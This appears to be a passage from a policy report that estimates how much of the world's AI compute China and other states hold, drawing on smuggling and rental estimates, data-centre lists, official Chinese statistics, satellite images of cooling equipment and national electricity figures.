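In 2026, *The Information* reported, citing two people, that about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, had been shipped into China through a group of Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that some of these chips may also be among Megaspeed's purchases. If the report is accurate and there is little overlap, they would more than double the number of chips in the known cases.

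### A figure in gigawatts

SemiAnalysis published a higher total on 4 December 2026. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that the firm's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so this figure must be converted before it can be compared with Epoch AI's range.

The servers in the Supermicro case contained about 141,000 H100e and would have needed more than 100 megawatts, so each megawatt would have supported at most about 1,400 H100e.

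1,500 megawatts × 1,400 H100e per megawatt = 2.1 million H100e

If the servers needed 150 megawatts instead, the same calculation would give 1.4 million H100e. A larger proportion of older chips would lower the result further, because older chips do less computing with the same electricity. The conversion therefore gives a range from about 1.4 million H100e, in the upper part of Epoch AI's interval, to about 2.1 million, well above it.

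The two figures are nearly a year apart, which could explain the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. To get from Epoch AI's total of 660,000 to the SemiAnalysis figure, smugglers would have had to bring in between 1.5 and 3 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, which is fast but possible. Any H200s in the SemiAnalysis figure that entered under licence would make little difference, since Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have reached the mainland.

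Part of SemiAnalysis's case rests on public trade statistics, the kind of evidence that Juniewicz used to find a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records. Nanos and colleagues identify at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Servers that China imported from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Even if all $11 billion paid for smuggled AI chips, it would buy about 620,000 H100e at the Supermicro ratio of compute to dollars. That would bring the total to around 1.3 million, just short of the lower conversion. The rest of SemiAnalysis's figure depends on private data that outsiders cannot check.

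If smugglers brought in as much in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the median total at the end of 2026 would be about 1.1 million H100e. Adding the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together gives a rough range of 0.5 to 2.9 million. This method usually makes a range too wide, but an error in the detection rate would push the estimates for both years in the same direction. The range is 1% to 6% of an expected world stock of about 50 million H100e and includes the converted SemiAnalysis figure.

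Smuggling may have slowed late in the year. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, rose to $2.8 million. Either scarcity or growing demand would raise the price, so the price alone is weak evidence of how many chips are getting through.

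### Computing rented abroad

Until November 2026, it was generally legal for a Chinese company to rent restricted American chips in another country. The export controls restricted where the chips went and who owned them, and a company that rents chips neither imports nor owns them. According to Grunewald, the main condition was that neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent could be headquartered in China. Sanctions and bans on certain uses, such as military ones, still applied.

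Ownership can still be hard to judge. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. If Megaspeed had defaulted, a change of ownership could have made a legal rental illegal without any chips moving.

The remote access rule that BIS (2026) announced in November took effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has 15,840 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, with linked data centres counted as one.

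Data centres that already served Chinese customers above that limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue. A count of rented compute on 31 December 2026 would fall during this transition, while some providers are waiting for a licence and others are dropping their Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, which gives providers another reason not to disclose them.

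Nobody has a reliable figure for rented compute. In August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The public estimates follow.

| Estimate | Rented compute | Period |
|---|---|---|
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | 670,000 to 9 million H100e | Not stated |
| ChinaTalk | about 1 million H100e | About end of 2025 |
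| ServerNews, relaying IFP | about 1 million H100e | 2026 |
| ServerNews, relaying IFP | 2.8 million H100e | End of 2027, forecast |

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a wide range because it sets bounds on what is possible. For the upper bound, the post takes the compute left over after American labs have rented theirs and estimates how much of it Chinese companies could be using. It considers the lower bound, 670,000, more likely if press reports of rental deals are accurate. But deals that reporters have missed would raise the total, so 670,000 could be an undercount, just as a count of known smuggling cases could be.

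The two estimates of about 1 million look more precise than they are. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report on IFP's study, gives no uncertainty range for its figure. The estimates are also for different dates, and IFP expects the market to nearly triple by the end of 2027, so the match between them does not confirm either one. If rentals grew quickly during 2026, at least one of the figures is wrong.

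Nvidia's rules may eventually provide better evidence. Downing reports that the company has set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. If the quota applies to capacity, Chinese companies can rent at most 49% of a partner's chips. Nvidia presumably checks compliance, and an estimator with access to those checks could add up actual contracts. Without that access, multiplying the partners' capacity by 49% would give an upper limit, but only for partners that obey the quota.

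Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and run them from China. The American chips in those data centres count towards the US share if compute is assigned by location, but towards China's if it is assigned by user.

### How much of China's compute comes from smuggling and rental

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. This estimate includes all the compute Chinese companies can use, wherever it is located, so it suits national shares based on use but would be far too high for shares based on location.

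Published estimates suggest that slightly more than half of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 was smuggled or rented abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China had 2.8 million H100e (90% interval 1.8 to 4.8 million), of which 452,000 smuggled and roughly 1 million rented H100e made up 52%. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is higher, and combining it with the same 1 million rented and about 1.3 million from official purchases and smaller Chinese makers gives 56%. The share is 42% with the lowest figures for both smuggling and rental, and 67% with Epoch AI's highest smuggling figure.

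IFP's figures for 2026 agree more closely with Grunewald's judgement. IFP puts the total computing power available to Chinese companies at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million rented abroad. If smuggling continued at its 2025 pace, smuggled chips would account for another 1.1 million of that total, and smuggled and rented chips together would make up 46% of it.

Adding estimates of smuggled and rented compute together can count some chips twice. Epoch AI includes up to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in its smuggling model. An estimator who assumed that Megaspeed rented out all 136,000 chips it imported would count those chips again as offshore rental, wrongly adding up to 111,000 H100e to China's total. The safest way to avoid this is to start from chips that auditors have found running in a data centre, and to count as rented only those with a known Chinese customer.

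Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, reaches a similar proportion using a different method. It forecasts that in 2027 the United States will have six times as much compute as Chinese companies can use. The ratio would rise to twelve if Washington shut off smuggling, remote access and licensed H200 sales. Assuming American capacity stayed about the same, these three sources would therefore supply about half of the compute Chinese companies can use. Smuggling and rental without the licensed H200s would supply somewhat less.

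## Checking against lists of data centres

Sales and customs estimates start with chips and work out where they went. Researchers can instead start with data centres, finding as many as they can, estimating the compute at each one and adding up the results by country. This method suits the example clause, which assigns compute by location, and a government that doubts an entry can go and look at the building. But nobody has a complete list, so the result depends on which sites the researchers found.

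### Building the AI supercomputer list

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses the best-documented list, and estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. The researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in twelve-day steps. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages, from which a language model extracted about 2,500 possible systems. They also used company announcements, records of well-known AI models and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that relies on voluntary submissions. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

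To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus, contain chips suited to training AI, and have at least 1% of the speed of the fastest system at the time. That minimum was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025. A hall with 1,500 H100s would have qualified if it opened in July 2024 but not in March 2025. The example clause has no such minimum, so it would count many halls that are too small for this list.

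The researchers used 470 of the 825 entries. They removed 113 planned systems, 99 that mostly fell below the minimum, 92 possible duplicates, and 51 that were doubtful or might not be on one site. Removing the planned systems mattered most. A later version of Epoch AI's table lists the second phase of an Abu Dhabi campus at 20 million H100e, as much as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. That entry probably explains most of the 23 million H100e listed for the United Arab Emirates in Voronoi's ranking.

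### How uneven coverage distorts a share

The researchers estimate that their list contains only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They compared it with public estimates of how many chips of each type existed by the end of 2024, and the results varied widely.

| Chip | Portion on the list |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
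| Nvidia H800 and A800, made for China | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | 0% |

Coverage by company is just as uneven. The list has 43% of the H100s that Meta said it owned, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. Companies that sell or rent out chips like to publicise large projects, while Google has little reason to announce where it puts the chips it uses itself.

Chinese owners have more reason to keep quiet, because publicity can bring American sanctions, especially if they have smuggled chips. When they do announce a system, they often leave out the type of chip or the number format behind the stated speed. Some give a single total for a zone with several campuses, or count server racks, which researchers can't easily convert to chips. It is therefore best to treat the list's Chinese total as a minimum. The researchers also withhold identifying details of the Chinese systems,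 because Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports had disappeared or now contained malware, so outsiders can't easily check the total.

Low coverage would not distort national shares if it were equally low everywhere. If it differs between two countries, the correction is:

true ratio = listed ratio × China's coverage ÷ American coverage

The list has five times as much American compute as Chinese. If it contains 20% of American capacity but only 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio is 5 × 10 ÷ 20, or 2.5 to 1. The table below shows the resulting shares, assuming the list contains 15% of the capacity in all other countries.

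| American coverage | Chinese coverage | True US share | True Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 63% | 25% |
| 15% | 15% | 75% | 15% |
| 10% | 20% | 84% | 8% |

All three rows fit the researchers' estimate that overall coverage is between 10% and 20%. On that information alone, China's share could be anywhere from 8% to 25%.

The only outside total for China comes from the market research firm IDC, which estimated that the country had 725 exaflops of AI compute at the end of 2024. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers. The listed Chinese systems add up to 146 exaflops, or 20% of IDC's figure. The list covered a smaller part of the world's compute, 9% to 12.5% judging by chip production or 14% to 16% judging by large companies' purchases. If both comparisons are right, the list overstates China's share, and the true figure is between 7%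 and 12%. That range includes the 10% that Epoch AI later got from customs records, which means much of the apparent fall from 15% may not have happened. If IDC left out smuggled chips, however, the list covered less than 20% of China's compute, and China's true share was somewhat higher.

The same comparison shows how a list can create a false trend. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, listed Chinese compute grew 3.5-fold while IDC's total grew 1.7-fold, because the list's coverage doubled from 10% to 20%. If a treaty took its shares directly from such a list, the researchers could push a country's share over the threshold just by finding more of its existing data centres.

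### Newer lists

Epoch AI's explorer of AI data centres began with 13 large American sites that held about 2.5 million H100e, or 15% of the world's compute (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 44% with 86 sites (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Epoch AI's latest estimate of the explorer's coverage is 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

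The researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, and searching for one site often turns up others. For example, while looking for a Meta campus in Ohio, they found data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. They concentrate on the largest sites, with a lower minimum size outside the United States, and mostly limit the list to sites that opened in 2024 or later. They add planned sites only after construction has started.

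A list of 99 sites can cover nearly half of the world's compute because the largest sites are so big. According to Epoch AI, the five with the most compute, all in the United States, hold about 4.9 million H100e, or 8% to 12% of the expected world total at the end of 2026. The rest of the world's compute will be harder to find. The listed sites have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, an average of about 160 megawatts each. If the missing 54% is in 50-megawatt sites with similar chips, there are about 370 of them. Epoch AI's researchers say that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

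The explorer also depends partly on the sales data. The researchers can rarely see which chips a building contains, so they estimate its power capacity and infer the chips from what the owner had bought about three months earlier, using Epoch AI's chip ownership database. To calculate coverage, they compare the result with Epoch AI's sales total. An error in the sales model, such as an undercount of Blackwells, could therefore affect both sides of the comparison. Only the evidence that the buildings exist, where they are and roughly how much power they can use is independent of the sales data.

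Most of the sites are American. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of the Chinese entries, a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100e. The compute that the Chinese government reports would fill more than 30 sites of that size. Dividing the explorer's American total by its world total would therefore greatly overstate the US share.

A database lists known and announced AI data centres in Europe of at least 10 megawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, uses it to estimate that European capacity will reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The forecast doesn't give the share of European capacity that the database covers, but we can estimate it from the other figures. The forecast puts world capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would make 66 gigawatts by the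 end of the year. It also assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the total, or 3.3 gigawatts. If so, the database contains about 60% of Europe's AI capacity. Alternatively, the database may be nearly complete and Europe's share closer to 3%.

Some of the missing capacity could be in ordinary data centres, which the database leaves out. MSP Channel's *The evolution of Europe's data centre landscape* puts the computing capacity of all European data centres at 14.8 gigawatts in 2025. If AI chips used a tenth of the roughly 12.8 gigawatts outside the database, they would account for the whole gap of 1.3 gigawatts. Europe 2031 says this hidden AI capacity is likely to be small, but does not measure it.

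Counting in gigawatts works reasonably well for comparing Europe with the United States, since both use the same chips, but it overstates China's share because Chinese-made chips do less computing with the same electricity. In the ownership data that Europe 2031 cites, China has about 5% of the world's AI compute measured in H100e but 11.5% measured in gigawatts.

### Official inventories

Governments can require data centres to report figures that researchers would otherwise have to estimate. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with significant energy use to report each year, and operators completed a second round in May 2025, according to *State of European Data Centres 2025* (2025), a survey by the industry association EUDCA. An estimator could use the European Commission's database of these reports to find sites missing from the European list and to check how much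 electricity they consume. But the Commission built the database to track energy performance and water use, so the estimator would still have to work out how much of that electricity goes to AI chips.

China comes closest to publishing the number the example clause depends on. Its government regularly announces a national total for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI compute.

| Date | Exaflops | Announced by | Number format given with the figure |
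|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | none |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry | 16-bit |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Government press conference | 16-bit |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | none |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Industry ministry | none |

The 2025 figure comes from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and the March figure from CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. The two June figures, from Xinhua and the Internet Info Agency (2026), differ by 10% although both describe China on the same date. Zhou and Zhao (2026) give the latest total in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* and report that it had grown 146% in a year.

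### Which chips and numbers the Chinese total includes

The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, gives the clearest public account of a Chinese counting method. To estimate the world's AI compute, it multiplies the number of accelerator chips shipped in each of the past six years by their average speed that year and adds up the results. It counts GPUs, custom AI processors and FPGAs (chips that customers can rewire for different tasks), whereas Epoch AI's sales data cover only the main AI chips of a few large makers. The white paper puts ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers in separate categories, a division CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) still uses. It also leaves out Hong Kong, so the ministry's total excludes any AI chips running there if the ministry does the same.

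This method gave China a very high share, at least half of the world's AI compute in 2020. CAICT put the world total at 107 exaflops. China had 135 exaflops of computing power of all kinds, and AI made up more than 40% of it, or over 54 exaflops. On the AI supercomputer list, China's share peaked at about 40% in early 2022, and the researchers were unsure whether that peak was real. The ministry may have changed its method since, but a broad definition of an AI chip could still make its totals larger than an outside count.

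The number format matters even more than the choice of chips. The processor in LineShine, a new Chinese supercomputer, has a peak speed of 60 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, 121 trillion on 32-bit numbers and 241 trillion on 16-bit numbers, according to Dongarra (2026). The 2021 white paper converted everything to 32-bit speed, while the March and June 2026 totals use 16-bit speed. To compare the September total with other estimates, an estimator has to divide it by the H100's speed in the same format.

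| If the 2,592 exaflops are | Speed of one H100 | China's total |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion per second | 1.3 million H100e |
| 16-bit | 990 trillion per second | 2.6 million H100e |
| 32-bit, at half the 16-bit speed | 495 trillion per second | 5.2 million H100e |

The 16-bit row is almost certainly the right one, since the September figure continues a series that used 16-bit speed three months earlier. But local governments supply their own figures, and an estimator can't be sure they all use the same format. Some may also use Nvidia's advertised speeds, which assume that half of the numbers in a calculation are zero and can be skipped, and so are usually double the speeds that apply to most work.

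Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125 exaflops of compute, 96% of it for AI, according to Lian (2026). That is about 120 exaflops for AI, or 121,000 H100e if the figure is for 16-bit speed and 61,000 if it is for 8-bit. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, which is in Hohhot, is two thirds of the 16-bit total but exceeds the 8-bit total. This rough comparison makes the 16-bit reading more plausible, unless Epoch AI has greatly overestimated the site or Huawei added many chips after the city compiled its figure.

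Converted to H100e, the national total is surprisingly close to outside estimates. The 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025 come to 1.6 million H100e. Outside estimates give about 1.3 million for official purchases and the smaller Chinese chipmakers, and adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips raises that to about 2 million. The government's total falls between the two, so we can't tell from it whether officials count smuggled chips. The closeness could also be a coincidence, if officials miss smuggled chips but include slow ones that Epoch AI ignores.

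Comparing compute totals without converting them to the same measure can produce large errors. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the ministry's March total with the combined speed of the Chinese machines in the Top500, about 0.3 exaflops. The Top500 measures 64-bit speed on a scientific benchmark, and China stopped submitting systems to it in 2022. The ministry's total is the combined 16-bit speed of AI chips across the whole country. Most of the 6,000-fold gap therefore comes from counting different machines and is not evidence of a secret stockpile. Dividing China's 16-bit exaflops by a world total in 8-bit exaflops would be a less obvious mistake, and would halve China's calculated share.

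The total is also a political target, and TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports a goal nearly four times the September figure. Officials who have to meet it have a reason to count generously, so other governments would want to check the figure before using it in a treaty. A national platform for monitoring and allocating compute may already hold some of the data they would need. CGTN reports that it had connected 1,370 of the 1,882 exaflops by March 2026. If inspectors could see the platform's records, they could check 73% of that total against individual sites.

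### Turning a list into limits on a share

A list of data centres can establish a minimum for the world's compute if its entries are sound. It can't establish the total, because failing to find more sites doesn't prove that there are none. The minimum also depends on the accuracy of the estimate for each site. For example, if compute is estimated from cooling equipment, a hall with cooling units on the roof but no chips inside would wrongly raise the minimum.

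Even an incomplete list can limit the participating states' share, provided that its coverage is known:

lowest share = coverage × participating states' part of the list

highest share = 100% − coverage × other states' part of the list

Suppose that participating states have 90% of the compute on Epoch AI's explorer. If the explorer covers 46% of the world's compute, they hold between 41% and 95% of the world total, depending on who has the rest. If it covers only 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, the range widens to between 27% and 97%.

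If X is 25, the list would be enough to declare the threshold crossed, even at the lower coverage. If X is 50 and coverage is 46%, an estimator would also need evidence that participating states hold about a sixth of the unlisted compute. Customs records could probably supply that evidence if the United States had joined. If X is 80, the participating states would need to hold more than 70% of the unlisted compute, and the decision would depend mainly on sites nobody has found yet.

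## Measuring capacity from satellite images and electricity use

Satellite images show a data centre's cooling equipment, though not the chips inside. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment limits how much power the chips can use and therefore how many can run. Epoch AI estimates the compute at most of the sites in its explorer this way. The method requires no permission from the owner or the host government, so it also works in states that have not ratified the treaty.

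### From cooling fans to megawatts

Researchers usually start with a news report or permit that names a town or county. They then search images of the area for a large building with rows of cooling units and backup generators, and a substation, which connects the site to the grid. A warehouse may be as big but lacks this combination. Epoch AI's researchers confirmed an Amazon campus in Mississippi by comparing its buildings with known ones in Indiana. The signs vary by country. Chinese substations are often inside a plain rectangular building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that some substations in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates are also indoors in buildings of this kind.

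The next step is to count and measure the cooling units. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans on top, while cooling towers have a few very large fans. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and its fans. The calculation is then:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

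IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The formula divides by an overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies. A whole site uses more than its IT power because cooling also needs electricity. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power use is 1.2 times its IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit implies 212 megawatts. Cooling capacity is between the IT power and the site's total power. Google's ratio of total power to IT power is 1.2, so the IT power should be between 175 and 210 megawatts.

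Judging by product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Errors have been smaller in practice. Where the researchers had another figure to compare with, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's estimate was 77% to 118% of it. But they had tuned the model partly on those same figures, so this was not a blind test. They think an estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are lognormal, the 90% interval is a factor of about 1.5 either way, or 65 to 154 megawatts for a site estimated at 100 megawatts.

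Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size.

Other evidence can reveal such mistakes. Epoch AI had six sources for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. For Colossus 1 in Memphis, the cooling equipment alone suggested 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300. The Federation of American Scientists' researcher got closer by looking at substations. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one, and another looked about the same size. The utility later confirmed that it would supply 150 megawatts.

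### One hundred megawatts with three kinds of chip

To convert power to compute, an estimator divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, and multiplies by the chip's speed:

H100e = IT power ÷ power per chip with overheads × H100e per chip

Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other equipment. The example uses Huawei's Horinger campus, discussed below, for Ascend chips and the ratio in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which lists 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts for that site, for Blackwell chips.

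| Chips | Power per chip | Number of chips | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 69,000 | 69,000 H100e |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 2.1 kW | 47,000 | 118,000 H100e |
| Huawei Ascend, mostly 910C | 1.5 kW | 66,000 | 48,000 H100e |

The Blackwell site has about 2.5 times as much compute as the Ascend site, although the two could look identical from above. Misidentifying the chips can therefore cause a bigger error than miscounting the fans. The H100 row fits Colossus 1 reasonably well. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 200,000 H100e in February 2025, which would need 290 megawatts at that row's rate.

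Newer chips don't always raise the compute per megawatt. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger, with Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, to add 37,000 H100e and 135 megawatts in 2028, or only 27,000 H100e per 100 megawatts. Part of the drop may come from the generous assumption about the 910C's 8-bit speed.

When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a building holds, it infers them from the owner's recent purchases. For a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025, this method suggests the B200. The inference becomes less reliable as a building ages and its owner replaces the hardware. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists the site at 199,000 H100e and 237 megawatts now, and projects 904,000 H100e and 395 megawatts for 2028. Power would rise by two thirds and compute 4.5-fold, so an estimator using images of the cooling equipment would miss most of the growth in compute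 without also knowing about the new chips.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The most detailed public study of a Chinese site is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026), which examines high-resolution images of Huawei's campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia.

The images show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded they probably don't house powerful AI chips and left them out. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three of the four show signs of activity. Some fans have coloured "ghosts" around them, which means they were turning when the satellite passed, and in one image water vapour is rising from a cooling tower. The fourth building was apparently not yet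 running, but Cottier and Bye expected it to start by December.

The rest of the estimate is inferred. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding development area, which leaves 170 megawatts for the three working buildings. Cottier and Bye then assume that Huawei filled them with the chips it was selling four months before each building opened. That gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

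The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom. If every rack were full instead of 76%, the estimate would rise to 107,000 H100e, still well inside the interval. If the buildings held Blackwells instead of Ascends, 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100e, far above it. No image rules out Blackwells. The evidence against them is that Huawei owns the site and its documents describe "hypernode" servers built for large AI models.

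The study also bears on the dispute over how many chips Huawei makes. According to Epoch AI's sales model, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used about 11% of them. If Huawei made only 200,000 Ascends in 2025, as the US Commerce Department estimated, this one campus would contain more than half a year's output. That is possible, but it makes the Commerce Department's estimate harder to believe. However, the chip count at Horinger itself depends on Epoch AI's assumptions about Huawei's sales, which weakens the argument.

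Cottier and Bye's main conclusion is that Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, which they describe as the world's largest AI data centre. The uncertainty in their Horinger estimate puts the figure between 3% and 13%, so the gap is large even at the top of the range. The gap looks much smaller when measured by electricity, because Horinger has 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2.

The official total for all of Inner Mongolia, like Hohhot's, fits the 16-bit reading of China's statistics better. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts the region's computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, without giving the number format. That would be 367,000 H100e if the figure is for 16-bit speed, but only 183,000 if it is for 8-bit. Cottier and Bye think a second campus in the region, run by VNET in Ulanqab, probably matches or slightly exceeds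 Horinger. Together the two campuses would account for almost 90% of the 8-bit total, leaving very little for all the region's other data centres, but a more believable 44% of the 16-bit total.

### Heat and exhaust fumes

Thermal cameras can help show whether a finished building is in use. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run and need cooling around the clock.

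Recent trials have been small. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-backed air-quality team, has been exploring whether the Landsat 8 satellite can measure the temperature of data centres, using one site in Atlanta as an example. Landsat's thermal pixels are about 100 metres wide, so a whole data hall may cover only a few of them. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images, has released one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows the cooling systems and substations of a large site in Rockdale, Texas. That site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, so heat can show that machines are running, but not that they are AI chips. Trials on single sites also can't establish how often the method would find a data centre or raise a false alarm.

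Exhaust can reveal sites that generate their own electricity. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, measured pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the United States every hour. Single observations were too noisy, so the researchers averaged them over two weeks, rotating each image so that the wind always pointed the same way. They tested the method on seven power plants with known emissions, found its estimates too low by a factor of 1.78, and corrected for this.

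The plume first appeared in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, and averaged 870 from March to mid-August 2026. Emissions rose later than the number of turbines did, which suggests that some turbines stood idle at first. A plume can help show when a site began to run, but only if its turbines emit heavily. The site's permit for permanent turbines with pollution controls allows about 47 kilograms an hour, which the method could not have detected. A site that takes clean power from the grid would produce no plume.

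Turbine capacity is also a poor guide to how much power a site uses, because owners install spares. By August 2026, Colossus 2 had 1,771 megawatts of turbines for 946 megawatts of IT power. Even with cooling included, the turbine capacity was roughly 35% to 55% more than the site needed.

### Sites that imagery misses

*How to Catch a GPU* covers only one published detection rate, from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test was small, and nobody was trying to hide the buildings in it. The pattern still makes sense, because small sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

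| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten) also can't rule out that a determined state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Missing such a site would be a serious failure in enforcing a pause, but it matters little for measuring a share, because even 100,000 H100e is only 0.2% of a world stock of 50 million. Hiding a full percentage point would take about fifty sites of 10,000 H100e each. Many small sites that nobody is hiding are a bigger problem for the example clause than one hidden site.

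Larger sites can be hard to measure even when their location is known. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. In a shared building, the same equipment cools both AI chips and ordinary servers. According to Scher and Thiergart, visual images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI. They suggest governments could look for underground sites with the geophysical methods they already use to detect secret construction.

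Partly filled sites lead to overestimates. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a campus in Inner Mongolia designed for about a gigawatt. 160,000 of these chips would use only about 280 megawatts at the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for the same model at Horinger. An estimator who counted the finished campus's cooling equipment and assumed the campus was full would overstate its compute more than threefold.

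Satellites are much better at showing that a building is unfinished. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structure of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman was complete. The Federation of American Scientists' researcher points out that an image taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations. Khazna first promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. The example clause counts only running chips, so an image like this is enough to exclude a site, whatever its owner has announced.

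### National electricity figures

An estimator could also start from each country's electricity use instead of from buildings. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than the year before.

Estimates for individual countries differ widely. The IEA's 2025 report attributed about 45% of global data centre electricity use in 2024 to the United States and 25% to China. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, estimates that data centres use 4% to 5% of US electricity. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* reports an estimate of 6% from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank.

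| Estimate | Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
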